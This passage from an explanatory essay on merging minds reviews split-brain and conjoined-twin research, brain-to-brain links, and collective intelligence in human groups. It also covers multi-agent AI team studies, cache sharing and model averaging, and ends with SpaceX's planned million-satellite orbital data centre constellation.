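*Split brain* (2017), by the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues, challenged the two-minds reading with five experiments on two patients. It confirmed that the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could tell when something appeared anywhere in view, where it was and often what it was, and they could answer equally well with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This was also true when they felt very confident, which Pinto's team took as a sign of conscious perception. The team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one perceiver. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), by Pinto, Villa and colleagues, similarly distinguished automatic processes, which are split, from conscious ones, which stay unified.

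De Haan and colleagues compare such a patient to someone watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. The viewer experiences both but can't fit them together.

Information could still pass between the halves of a cut brain through the deeper connections that surgeons leave in place. It could also pass through *cross-cueing*, in which one half makes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, and the other half detects it. A patient may also point correctly with the "wrong" hand without any information crossing, because each half has some control over the arm on its own side.

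A patient called LB showed how cross-cueing might work. When researchers flashed a number from 2 to 9 on his left, he could name it, but larger numbers took him longer. He explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". Counting this way is an exchange of messages inside one head, the lowest of the degrees of unity. If Pinto's patients did the same, their unified answers could have come from two agents with a good signalling system.

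Volz and colleagues think the two halves of the brain probably did signal to each other. They say one of Pinto's patients could report a picture's location but not its identity when one half saw the picture and the other controlled the response. A slight eye movement can signal "upper left" much more easily than "bicycle". Pinto's team replied that the patient pointed equally quickly with either hand, which left no time for signals. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could have made the signals very fast, and that Pinto's team had not reported how long the spoken answers took.

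A newer group of patients in Germany has tried a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. The psychologist Michael Miller told a March 2026 symposium that he found no sign of unified control, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). At the same meeting Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, again argued that a person with a divided brain is still a single agent. Both could be right about their own patients, because Pinto's patients had lived with a divided brain for many years, while the German patients had surgery much more recently and had less time to compensate.

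### A centimetre of fibre

One of the German patients, BT, had an operation to cut his whole corpus callosum, but the surgeon stopped when a nearby artery became congested. About a centimetre remained at the back, in a region called the *splenium*, which researchers associate mainly with vision. They expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but almost nothing else.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared him with three patients whose cut was complete. In one test, a researcher touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate the matching finger on the other hand. The table gives the results of this test and three others that require information to cross between the halves.

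| Test | BT (remnant left) | NR (full cut) | TJ (full cut) | LJ (full cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers shown on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Say whether the numbers of fingers on both sides match | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Not tested | 2 of 4 |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

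All four patients did well at versions of the touch test that needed only one half of the brain. TJ found the right spot all 26 times when she answered with the hand the researcher had touched. But when she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there.

Some rows are weaker evidence than others. NR named only one object fewer than BT, and Bekir and colleagues count his score as a failure because it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The touch test is much more convincing, since BT made no errors and the other three together got 7 right out of 41.

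Brain scans showed the same pattern. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured which regions became active together while six patients rested in a scanner. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four had a complete cut, one kept about 62 percent of the corpus callosum, and BT kept roughly 10 percent. Compared with 100 healthy adults, the four with complete cuts had much less coordination between the halves of the brain, while the other two looked nearly normal. A complete cut may not remove all coordination, however, since a later abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society notes that some networks for sensation and movement still appeared integrated.

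BT had six years to recover before these tests. Earlier patients with similar remnants, tested within months of surgery, had trouble with some senses but not others. Miller suspects that the brain reroutes signals during the first year after surgery, and his team found unusual pathways running from the front of BT's brain toward the back. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had the trouble that earlier patients did.

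The neuroscientist Christof Koch counts these patients as support for the exclusion rule, which implies that one mind abruptly becomes two once a surgeon has cut enough fibres. BT's results fit that prediction, but they fit a gradual change equally well if a tenth of the fibres is more than enough to connect the hemispheres. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from patients with fewer intact fibres than BT. An earlier patient, JKN, may have been such a case, and he had selective problems rather than a complete disconnection. This suggests a gradual change, but researchers probably tested him within a year of surgery, so he might have improved later. Performance on these tests could also change gradually even if the number of minds changed all at once.

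### Twins with a bridge between their brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins who were born joined at the head. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* describes brain images that show a thin line of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon calls it a *thalamic bridge* because it connects one girl's *thalamus* to the other's. The thalamus is a region that relays signals from the senses to the rest of the brain.

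The anatomy is the best-established fact about the twins. Much of the rest comes from their family, doctors and journalists. Big Think's *Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reports that the doctors believed one girl's sensations could cross to the other, and repeats the story that when one drinks, the other feels it. According to some headlines, the twins see through each other's eyes. When the girls were four, The Daily Beast reported that nobody had done a controlled study, though simple experiments suggested that sensations might cross between them.

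A controlled study would need only simple equipment. A researcher could touch one twin at random moments, out of the other's sight, and ask the other what she felt, while someone who didn't know the correct answers recorded her replies. The main difficulty is that the girls share a skull. When one flinches or swallows, the other's head moves, so the researcher would have to rule out the same kind of cues that complicate the split-brain tests.

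Even a perfect score would not show whether the girls share sensations. If a touch on Krista's hand sends a signal through her thalamus, across the bridge and into Tatiana's brain, each brain might produce its own sensation, just as two televisions show the same match from one broadcast. Or both girls might have a single sensation. In *A case of shared consciousness*, Cochrane accepts that no practical experiment can directly tell these possibilities apart. He argues that the girls most likely do share experiences, because the brain handles particular contents in particular places. If Tatiana's brain uses the activity in Krista's brain instead of copying it, both girls have the same sensation.

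The weakest part of the argument concerns the bridge between the twins' brains. The thalamus passes on signals that other regions process further, so the signals crossing the bridge may be largely raw material from which each brain builds its own experience. If Cochrane is still right, the twins share experiences without having merged. That would support Roelofs's view that subjects can overlap and pose a serious problem for the exclusion rule.

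### Messages between brains

Researchers have also used machines to link separate brains. In 2013 a team at the University of Washington recorded one person's intention to move and used a magnetic pulse to trigger the movement in another person. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to three people playing a game like Tetris.

Two of the players, the senders, could see the whole screen and had to decide whether a falling block needed turning. The third, the receiver, controlled the block but could not see the gap it had to fill. Each sender answered by staring at one of two lights, one flashing 17 times a second for "rotate" and the other 15 times a second for "do not rotate". Electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm in the sender's brain, and a computer sent the answer over the internet. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head then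 produced a flash of light in the receiver's vision for "rotate" and no flash for "do not rotate". The receiver answered using the same kind of flashing lights. The senders then saw the result and could send a correction.

Five groups played 16 rounds each and got an average of 13 right, or 81.25 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. In every group, the software made one sender unreliable by reversing the correct answer in ten of the 16 rounds. The receivers gradually learned from the flashes alone to follow the other sender.

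Very little information got through. Each exchange would have carried one bit if the receiver's choices had always matched the sender's, but the reliable senders conveyed about a third of a bit. A standard correction for small samples lowers this to about 0.29 bits and puts the figure for the unreliable senders at almost zero.

Researchers have linked animals' brains more directly, because they can implant electrodes in them. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm. A computer combined recordings from their brains but sent no signals back, so the monkeys were more like three people pushing one car than like parts of one brain. In a separate experiment, researchers both recorded from and stimulated the brains of several rats. The linked rats solved simple computing problems, including a forecast based on weather data from a local airport.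 The rats knew nothing about weather or working together, and their output was a forecast only to the people who had chosen what each pulse stood for.

All of these are forms of messaging. A BrainNet receiver sees a flash and has to remember what it means, as with a tap on the shoulder. The receiver doesn't get the sender's view of the screen or the reasoning behind the answer. BT needs no such code to name an object in his left hand. The linked people shared a goal for an hour or so, as people do in any cooperative game.

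Progress has been slow since then. The survey *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses BrainNet as an example of linked brains. According to the survey, faster wireless networks should help turn an "Internet of Brains" into practical applications. But getting information out of one brain and into another is much harder than transmitting it between them. Wireless speed is hardly the obstacle, since an ordinary internet connection easily carried BrainNet's one bit.

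### How many links a merger would need

BT's case gives a rough idea of how many connections are enough to keep two halves working as one. The corpus callosum is usually estimated to have 200 to 250 million fibres, though Fabri and Polonara (2023) gives a range of 200 to 800 million. A tenth of the usual estimate is 20 to 25 million. This assumes fibres are equally dense along the whole bundle, which is only approximately true.

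Brain implants have far fewer channels than BT's remnant. Neuralink's N1, first implanted in a person in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 20,000 fibres in the remnant. A device with ten times as many electrodes would still have only one for every 2,000. The comparison is rough, because one electrode can pick up signals from several nerve cells. Many implants for people only record, but a link between two people would also need to stimulate both brains.

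The first BrainGate implant, placed in a volunteer in 2004, had 96 electrodes. Going from 96 to 1,024 in 20 years means the number doubled about every six years. At that pace, reaching 20 million would take more than 80 years. Two devices are very weak evidence of a trend, though, and AI that sped up engineering could make the wait much shorter.

Speech is an even narrower channel. Linguists who compared 17 languages in 2019 found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second. Nobody knows how much useful information one callosal fibre carries. If it were one bit a second, BT's remnant would carry 20 million bits a second, about 500,000 times as much as speech. Even if 99 percent of that repeated what neighbouring fibres carried, the remnant would still carry about 5,000 times as much as speech.

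Judging by the partial cut, a merger might need perhaps 20 million links rather than hundreds of millions. That is consistent with Sotala and Valpola's guess that their "reverse split-brain operation" would take at least millions. The minimum could be lower still, since BT may have more links left than he needs.

However, the two halves of BT's brain had already worked together for 22 years. They grew in one body, learned the same language at the same time and stored memories of the same events. The surgery also left the deeper connections between them intact. Those connections were not enough on their own in the patients with complete cuts, but they may have helped the remnant. Because of their shared history, the halves may also need to exchange less information than two separate minds would.

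Each brain stores what it knows in its own patterns, so a link between two separate brains would have to carry enough signals for each to learn the other's patterns, and then keep carrying detail that neither could fill in from memory. That could take far more than 20 million connections. The link might also have to connect many different regions, because BT's halves could reroute signals along internal pathways that already led to the right places.

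People born without a corpus callosum show how much growing up together matters. They often have no disconnection symptoms, even though they lack all the fibres that the surgeons cut. In some of them, researchers have found unusual bundles of fibres that connect the halves by other routes. A growing brain can apparently build its own route if the usual one is missing, but an adult brain probably can't do this nearly as much. The twins' bridge also formed before birth. BT's case is more encouraging for adults if his brain did reorganise after the age of 22, though it would have done so around connections it already had.

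### Counting the minds

None of these studies includes a test for how many subjects of experience are present. In their review, De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the split-brain dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet show whether a divided brain contains one conscious agent or two. They also consider answers in between, such as one and a half points of view, or two agents that share only some experiences.

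Theories of consciousness don't help much, because they disagree about these patients too. Integrated information theory implies that a complete cut leaves two minds, and global workspace theory seems to imply the same. Recurrent processing theory, which separates consciousness from attention and the ability to report, allows a single mind to have experiences that it can't combine. On that theory, Joe might have experienced both the word "Texas" and his own puzzled answer.

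In a *hemispherotomy*, a more extreme operation, surgeons leave a diseased half of the brain in place but cut nearly all its connections to the rest of the brain and the body. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that a network of regions active in ordinary resting brains stays active there. That half can't speak, point or press a button, so no behavioural test could show whether it is conscious.

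De Haan and colleagues propose a test that does not rely on behaviour. A researcher would ask a split-brain patient to choose freely among four options and indicate the choice only by imagining something, such as playing tennis. A scanner would read each half of the brain separately. If two independent agents chose at random, their choices would match about a quarter of the time. Matches on nearly every trial would suggest one agent, though not conclusively, because two agents with the same memories might prefer the same options.

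The same test could be useful for two people with a cable between their brains. They could take it before, during and after the link, and their habits would differ enough that a sudden run of matching choices would be some evidence that they were acting as one agent. The test would still not show how many subjects were having experiences.

Researchers may soon have no split-brain patients to study. Surgeons now rarely perform the complete operation, and Pinto said in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) that the number of patients was falling rapidly. Miller's group has begun to follow new patients from the time of surgery, which could at least show whether a brain like BT's stays unified after the operation or loses its unity and later regains it.

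## Experiments with groups of people and AI agents

Groups are easy to find, whereas split-brain patients are becoming rare. Groups of AI agents are the easiest to study, because a researcher can run the same group hundreds of times and change a single instruction. An *agent* here is a language model that works in steps, for example by searching the web, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

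### Do groups have a general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. The two studies had 699 participants in total.

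Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study the average correlation between two tasks was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A method called factor analysis then finds the single score that best accounts for the differences between groups on all the tasks together. If five tasks had nothing in common, one score could account for only about a fifth of those differences. With an average correlation of 0.28, the share should be about

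(1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.42.

Woolley and colleagues found 43 percent in the first study and 44 percent in the second, about twice what unrelated tasks would give. They called the score *c*, for collective intelligence.

A group's *c* had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at checkers, and so accounted for about 27 percent of the differences in results between groups (0.52²). Members' average intelligence did not reliably predict the result. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and when nobody dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the photograph test.

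Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested this in three studies with 312 people. They found that the intelligence of individual members accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in group intelligence, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped.

Pooling the studies has not settled the dispute. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, which means *c* accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Members' average intelligence correlated even more weakly with performance, at 0.06, but that figure comes from only 366 groups, and earlier reviews of group performance had put it at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also noted that every attempt to reproduce *c* by Woolley or her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt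 partly or completely failed.

A few weeks later Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, reported strong support for *c* from 1,356 groups with 5,279 members. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't the independent confirmation that Rowe and colleagues asked for. The article *High-performing teams* describes a possible compromise, in which *c* exists for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles but splits into several abilities when groups have to plan, negotiate or be creative.

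In a study that Rowe and colleagues list, groups who could only type messages to each other had nearly as strong a common factor as groups who talked face to face (41 percent against 49). This is relevant to linking minds more closely because faces and voices carry far more information than typed text, yet they made little difference. But the study had only 32 groups in one condition and 36 in the other, and the increase from typing to talking is tiny compared with the increase from talking to a cable between brains.

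Even if *c* is real, it does not make a group a single mind. A family may be reliably good at cooking, moving house and pub quizzes because its members get on well, but they still have separate memories.

### When teams of AI agents do better than one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a team either worked independently and had their answers pasted together, debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or reported to a coordinator while also talking to one another. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent, so a team could not do better just by doing more reasoning.

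The table shows a single agent's success rate and how much the best and worst kinds of team changed it. The changes are relative, so +81 percent for finance means the rate rose from 35 to 63 percent.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Working at a command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
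| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations, and a coordinator then combines what they found. In Minecraft planning, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. In a team of three, one agent researched the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and only the third did useful work.

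The teams' average gain across all six tasks was practically zero (−0.3 percent). The best-supported pattern in the study was that teams seldom helped much once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because they rest on only 20 problems per combination. The models are also old by now; the strongest were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models can do more of these tasks alone, so teams would have less to add unless people gave them harder work.

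Teams that mixed different models did not do clearly better than teams built from a single model. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web task. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The test was small, but it gives little support to the idea that minds automatically gain by joining others that know different things.

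### Why coordination costs grow

In a group where everybody talks to everybody, *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three agents form 3 pairs, ten form 45, and a thousand form 499,500. Each agent also has to read what the others write, which uses time and computing it could have spent on the task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues measured this by counting turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. For *n* agents the total number of turns was roughly

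T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. In a large team, doubling the number of agents multiplies the turns by about 3.3, so each agent takes part in more turns as the team grows. The formula averages over very different kinds of team. Three independent agents needed 11 turns, while three that debated needed 26. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for thinking.

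*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of agents building web applications, found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. The result does not contradict the earlier optimum of three or four agents, because these teams could use more computing as they grew and the study measured text processed per agent. Both results suggest that agents that communicate a lot work best in small teams.

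Large organisations use hierarchy to avoid this problem. A thousand agents arranged as a tree, each reporting to one superior, need only 999 links, instead of the 499,500 needed to link every pair. But the agents at the top work from summaries, as in Sandberg's layered mind. The effort of coordination therefore limits how closely a large society of agents can link its members much more than it limits the society's size.

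### Looking for a whole beyond the parts

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it has more chances to get the answer right. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure whether a group has structure that its members lack.

His ten agents played a guessing game in which each proposed a number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many players there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the group overshoots. For example, when the total is 4 too low and every agent adds 1, it becomes 6 too high. To hit the target, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

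Riedl's measurements use the idea of *synergy*, meaning information that several things give together but none gives separately. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever two coins land on different sides. You learn nothing about the lamp from seeing one coin, but if you see both, you can work out whether it is lit. The opposite is *redundancy*, where several things give the same information, as two thermometers in the same room do.

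To look for synergy in the game, Riedl asked how well the group's current error predicts its error in the next round, and subtracted what each agent's guess predicts separately:

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)].

V is the group's error now, V′ is its error in the next round, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, each measured from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the information, in bits, that A provides about B. As a made-up example, suppose the group's error provides 0.5 bits about its error in the next round and each agent's guess provides 0.02. Then S = 0.5 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.3. Because S is positive, some of the information exists only at the group level.

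The measure can miss coordination. If each of the ten guesses carried the same 0.1 bits, the formula would subtract those bits ten times and give −0.5, even if the agents were working together well. Riedl therefore also tested pairs and trios of agents, and compared the results with those from data scrambled to remove any coordination.

He ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. All three produced some synergy, but the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with the third set. Agents given that set also settled most clearly into different roles.

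The evidence for synergy is weaker than it may sound. On the main test, about 3.5 percent of the groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. The case for synergy rests on pooling hundreds of groups and on the other tests. Trios in the third condition also predicted no more than the best pair within them. Riedl attributes this to each agent adjusting to the signal about the total without forming particular links with other agents, much as rowers can follow a drum without watching each other.

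The better-coordinated groups did not win significantly more often, but groups with both synergy and redundancy succeeded more, which would make sense if players need a common aim and different roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that performance improves only when both are present. Riedl is more cautious, because the two measures and performance all change together during a game, and his results come from only one game. He also warns against reading synergy as a sign of consciousness, since it can appear in very simple systems.

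Larger groups did worse even though their members exchanged no messages. In an earlier round of tests with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 percent. At that rate, going from 3 members to 15 would cut the odds by almost two-thirds, since 0.92¹² ≈ 0.37.

### One model with many voices

A single model can also behave like a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested the debate-like reasoning that Evans and colleagues cite. They collected reasoning steps for 8,262 problems and had another AI model look for signs of conversation, such as asking a question and then answering it, or switching to an opposing view. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions more often than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The difference was about 35 percentage points after adjusting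 for text length.

To test whether the conversational style helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues changed it by altering the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that separates this activity into 32,768 patterns, and chose one that is active when someone in a conversation says "Oh!" in surprise. They added this pattern to the model's activity at every step while it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

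The model normally solved 27.1 percent of the puzzles. It solved 54.8 percent with the pattern strengthened and 23.8 percent with the pattern weakened. The reasoning also contained more questions, changes of view and disagreements when the pattern was stronger.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the surprise pattern. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its work and go back over earlier steps more often, which by the study's estimate explains about a fifth of the gain. "Oh!" may mainly help a model notice mistakes, with no second point of view involved.

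A separate training experiment better supports the idea that conversation helps. When Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and proper formatting, the models began to produce self-questioning text, though this was not rewarded. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in the reward-based training.

Even so, all the voices came from one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so no separate systems merged. One model can produce a convincing argument between several voices, just as a novelist can write one between several characters.

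### Passing internal states

AI agents that communicate in words share almost none of what they compute. A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what the token means in context, and uses them to choose the next token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A single list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Most of those bits are probably useless to other agents, but a better channel could still convey much more than words do.

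Models save some of these lists in a *cache* so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. An agent can pass this cache to another copy of the same model, which then continues almost as if it had read and written everything itself. LatentMAS, a method published in late 2025, connects agents this way. Its developers reported that these agents answered more accurately, and used far fewer tokens, than agents that wrote to each other.

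Two different models can't simply swap caches, because their lists may have different lengths and the same position in a list means different things in each. Cache-to-Cache, another method from 2025, leaves both models unchanged and trains a small network to convert the sender's cache into the receiver's format and blend it with the receiver's own cache. The receiver then writes the answer. In the developers' tests, the receiver was more accurate and about twice as fast as when the sender wrote it a message.

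The uploads Albert and Bob would need a similar translator. Ten different models would need 90 translators to cover every pair in both directions, but only 20 if all ten could convert to and from one common format. This is an argument for the kind of standard that Sotala and Valpola propose for exocortices.

Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that their results on team size could change if agents shared their internal states directly, because much of the overhead they measured comes from putting everything into words. Some overhead would remain, since each agent would still have to process what it received.

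### Averaging two models into one

Engineers can also combine models permanently. They take two models of the same design, line up their weights, and average each corresponding pair to produce a third model of the same size.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two networks remove the minus sign from a number, so that 3 and −3 each become 3. Each network has two internal units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result only if it is positive. The network adds what the two units pass on.

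| | First unit's weight | Second unit's weight | Answer for 3 | Answer for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B compute the same function, but their units have swapped roles. Averaging the two networks cancels them out, so the new network outputs 0 for every input.

Each layer of a large model has thousands of units. Two models trained from different random weights end up with similar jobs in different units, so averaging the models usually produces nonsense. Copies of one trained model largely avoid this problem, because most units keep their jobs when engineers give each copy some extra training. The extra training also changes the weights only slightly, and small changes often combine without much interference.

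In 2022 researchers averaged many versions of one image-recognition model, each with slightly different extra training, and got a model more accurate than the best of them. In 2025 a team at Meta averaged related language models with different strengths, choosing how much each should count. The resulting model, described in *Souper-Model*, beat all of them on a test of using software tools.

Engineers can sometimes successfully average models with separate origins by first reordering the units of one to match the other. In the example, swapping network B's units makes it identical to network A. This has worked for some image-recognition models, but both models must have learned roughly the same things. If one has a unit for recognising handwriting and the other has nothing like it, no reordering will produce a match.

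Averaging therefore has the same drawback as merging within a family of copies: the minds that are easiest to combine have the least to teach each other. Brains are even less suitable because they don't start as copies of a common original. Different minds would need something closer to a translator, which lets them share what they know while staying separate.

### Similar answers from separate models

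Models can also resemble each other without being linked. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined those answers. They recorded what each metaphor compared time to and grouped the answers using several methods, and all the results contradicted the claim of two clusters. They also objected that the original paper compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will seem similar when the comparison is a soup recipe. Some similarity remained under a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues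 left open whether the hivemind effect is real.

AI models that behaved identically would still not be one mind. Suppose two copies of a model run in different buildings and give the same answer to every question. If you tell one of them your phone number, the other still won't have it. Today's models are probably similar because they were trained on much of the same text, just as two students may make the same mistake because they used the same textbook.

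Agents that think alike can often predict each other, which can make cooperation easier, but their similarity can also make the group worse at its task. In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents that all react the same way keep overshooting the target.

### How much unity these experiments reach

| Case | Closest degree of unity | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| People solving tasks in groups | Shared goals | Memories and points of view |
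| Teams of AI agents | Shared goals, with some shared records | Most of each agent's working memory |
| Agents in the guessing game | Shared goals | Guesses, which no other agent sees |
| One model with many voices | One agent from the start | Nothing, since nothing separate was joined |
| Models that pass caches | Shared memory, for one task | Weights, and everything outside the cache |
| Averaged models | One agent, if the new model acts as one | The original models, unless someone deletes them |
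| Models that give similar answers | None | Everything |

Averaging models comes closest to the merger in the written scenarios, but it produces a new model, and the old ones can keep running. Passing caches leaves both models in place and gives one access to some of what the other has processed, which is a small step toward the linked exocortices that Sotala and Valpola imagined.

None of these experiments can show how many subjects of experience are present, because they all measure answers, messages or internal numbers, and a group and a single mind could produce the same ones. They also provide little evidence about whether minds would choose to merge, since the researchers gave the agents their goals and decided how to link them, and the agents had no property or secrets to lose. The groups were also nowhere near planetary size. Riedl's largest group had 15 members, and it had more trouble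 agreeing on a number than a group of three did.

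## Observations: the build-out so far and the sky

Riedl's largest group had 15 agents, but companies already run computers that together use as much power as dozens of large power stations produce. One of these companies has begun to describe its plans in the language of the written scenarios.

### A million satellites

In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the AI company he had founded three years earlier. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Musk described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". He also wrote of "self-growing bases on the Moon", a civilisation on Mars and expansion beyond it.

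Three days earlier SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to run up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeats the company's description of the satellites as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization". In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the energy they use, and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star.

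The FCC approved the plan, now named Starmind, on 25 November 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), the order sets four deadlines, and SpaceX loses the authorisation if it misses them. The last column of the table gives the average pace needed between deadlines.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average pace since the last deadline |
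|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

According to Universe Today, SpaceX's factory makes roughly 70 Starlink internet satellites a week, or about 3,600 a year. The final stretch would need nearly 70 times that rate, and the satellites would be much larger, at 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

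Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business and a competitor of Starlink, had asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's plan, calling it "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX had asked to be excused from the usual deployment deadlines and from the bond that companies forfeit when they miss them, and it sought permission only for "up to" a million satellites. Amazon Leo suspected that SpaceX was trying to reserve orbits it might never use. The FCC's four deadlines partly address this complaint, though the first requires only a single satellite within seven years.

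Amazon Leo also argued that launching a million satellites would take centuries, even with every rocket in the world. Crisolago (2026), in *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*, quotes a figure of more than 220 years, or about 4,500 satellites a year. SpaceX is counting on its new rocket, Starship, which Musk has claimed will one day fly every hour with up to 200 tons on board. That would be 1.75 million tons a year. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers* reports that he expects 100 kilowatts of computing from each ton. A satellite with a peak of 250 kilowatts would then weigh 2.5 tons, and hourly flights could lift a million of them in about 17 months.

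The two estimates differ by a factor of about 150, and nearly all of the difference comes from SpaceX's Starship rocket. Mogensen, in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, described Starship as behind schedule and largely unproven at launching satellites. SpaceX is more careful with investors than with the public. Satellite Today's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company warned investors the orbital computing plan is unproven and may never be profitable. It seems quite likely that some computing satellites will fly, but rather unlikely that a million will be working by 2040.

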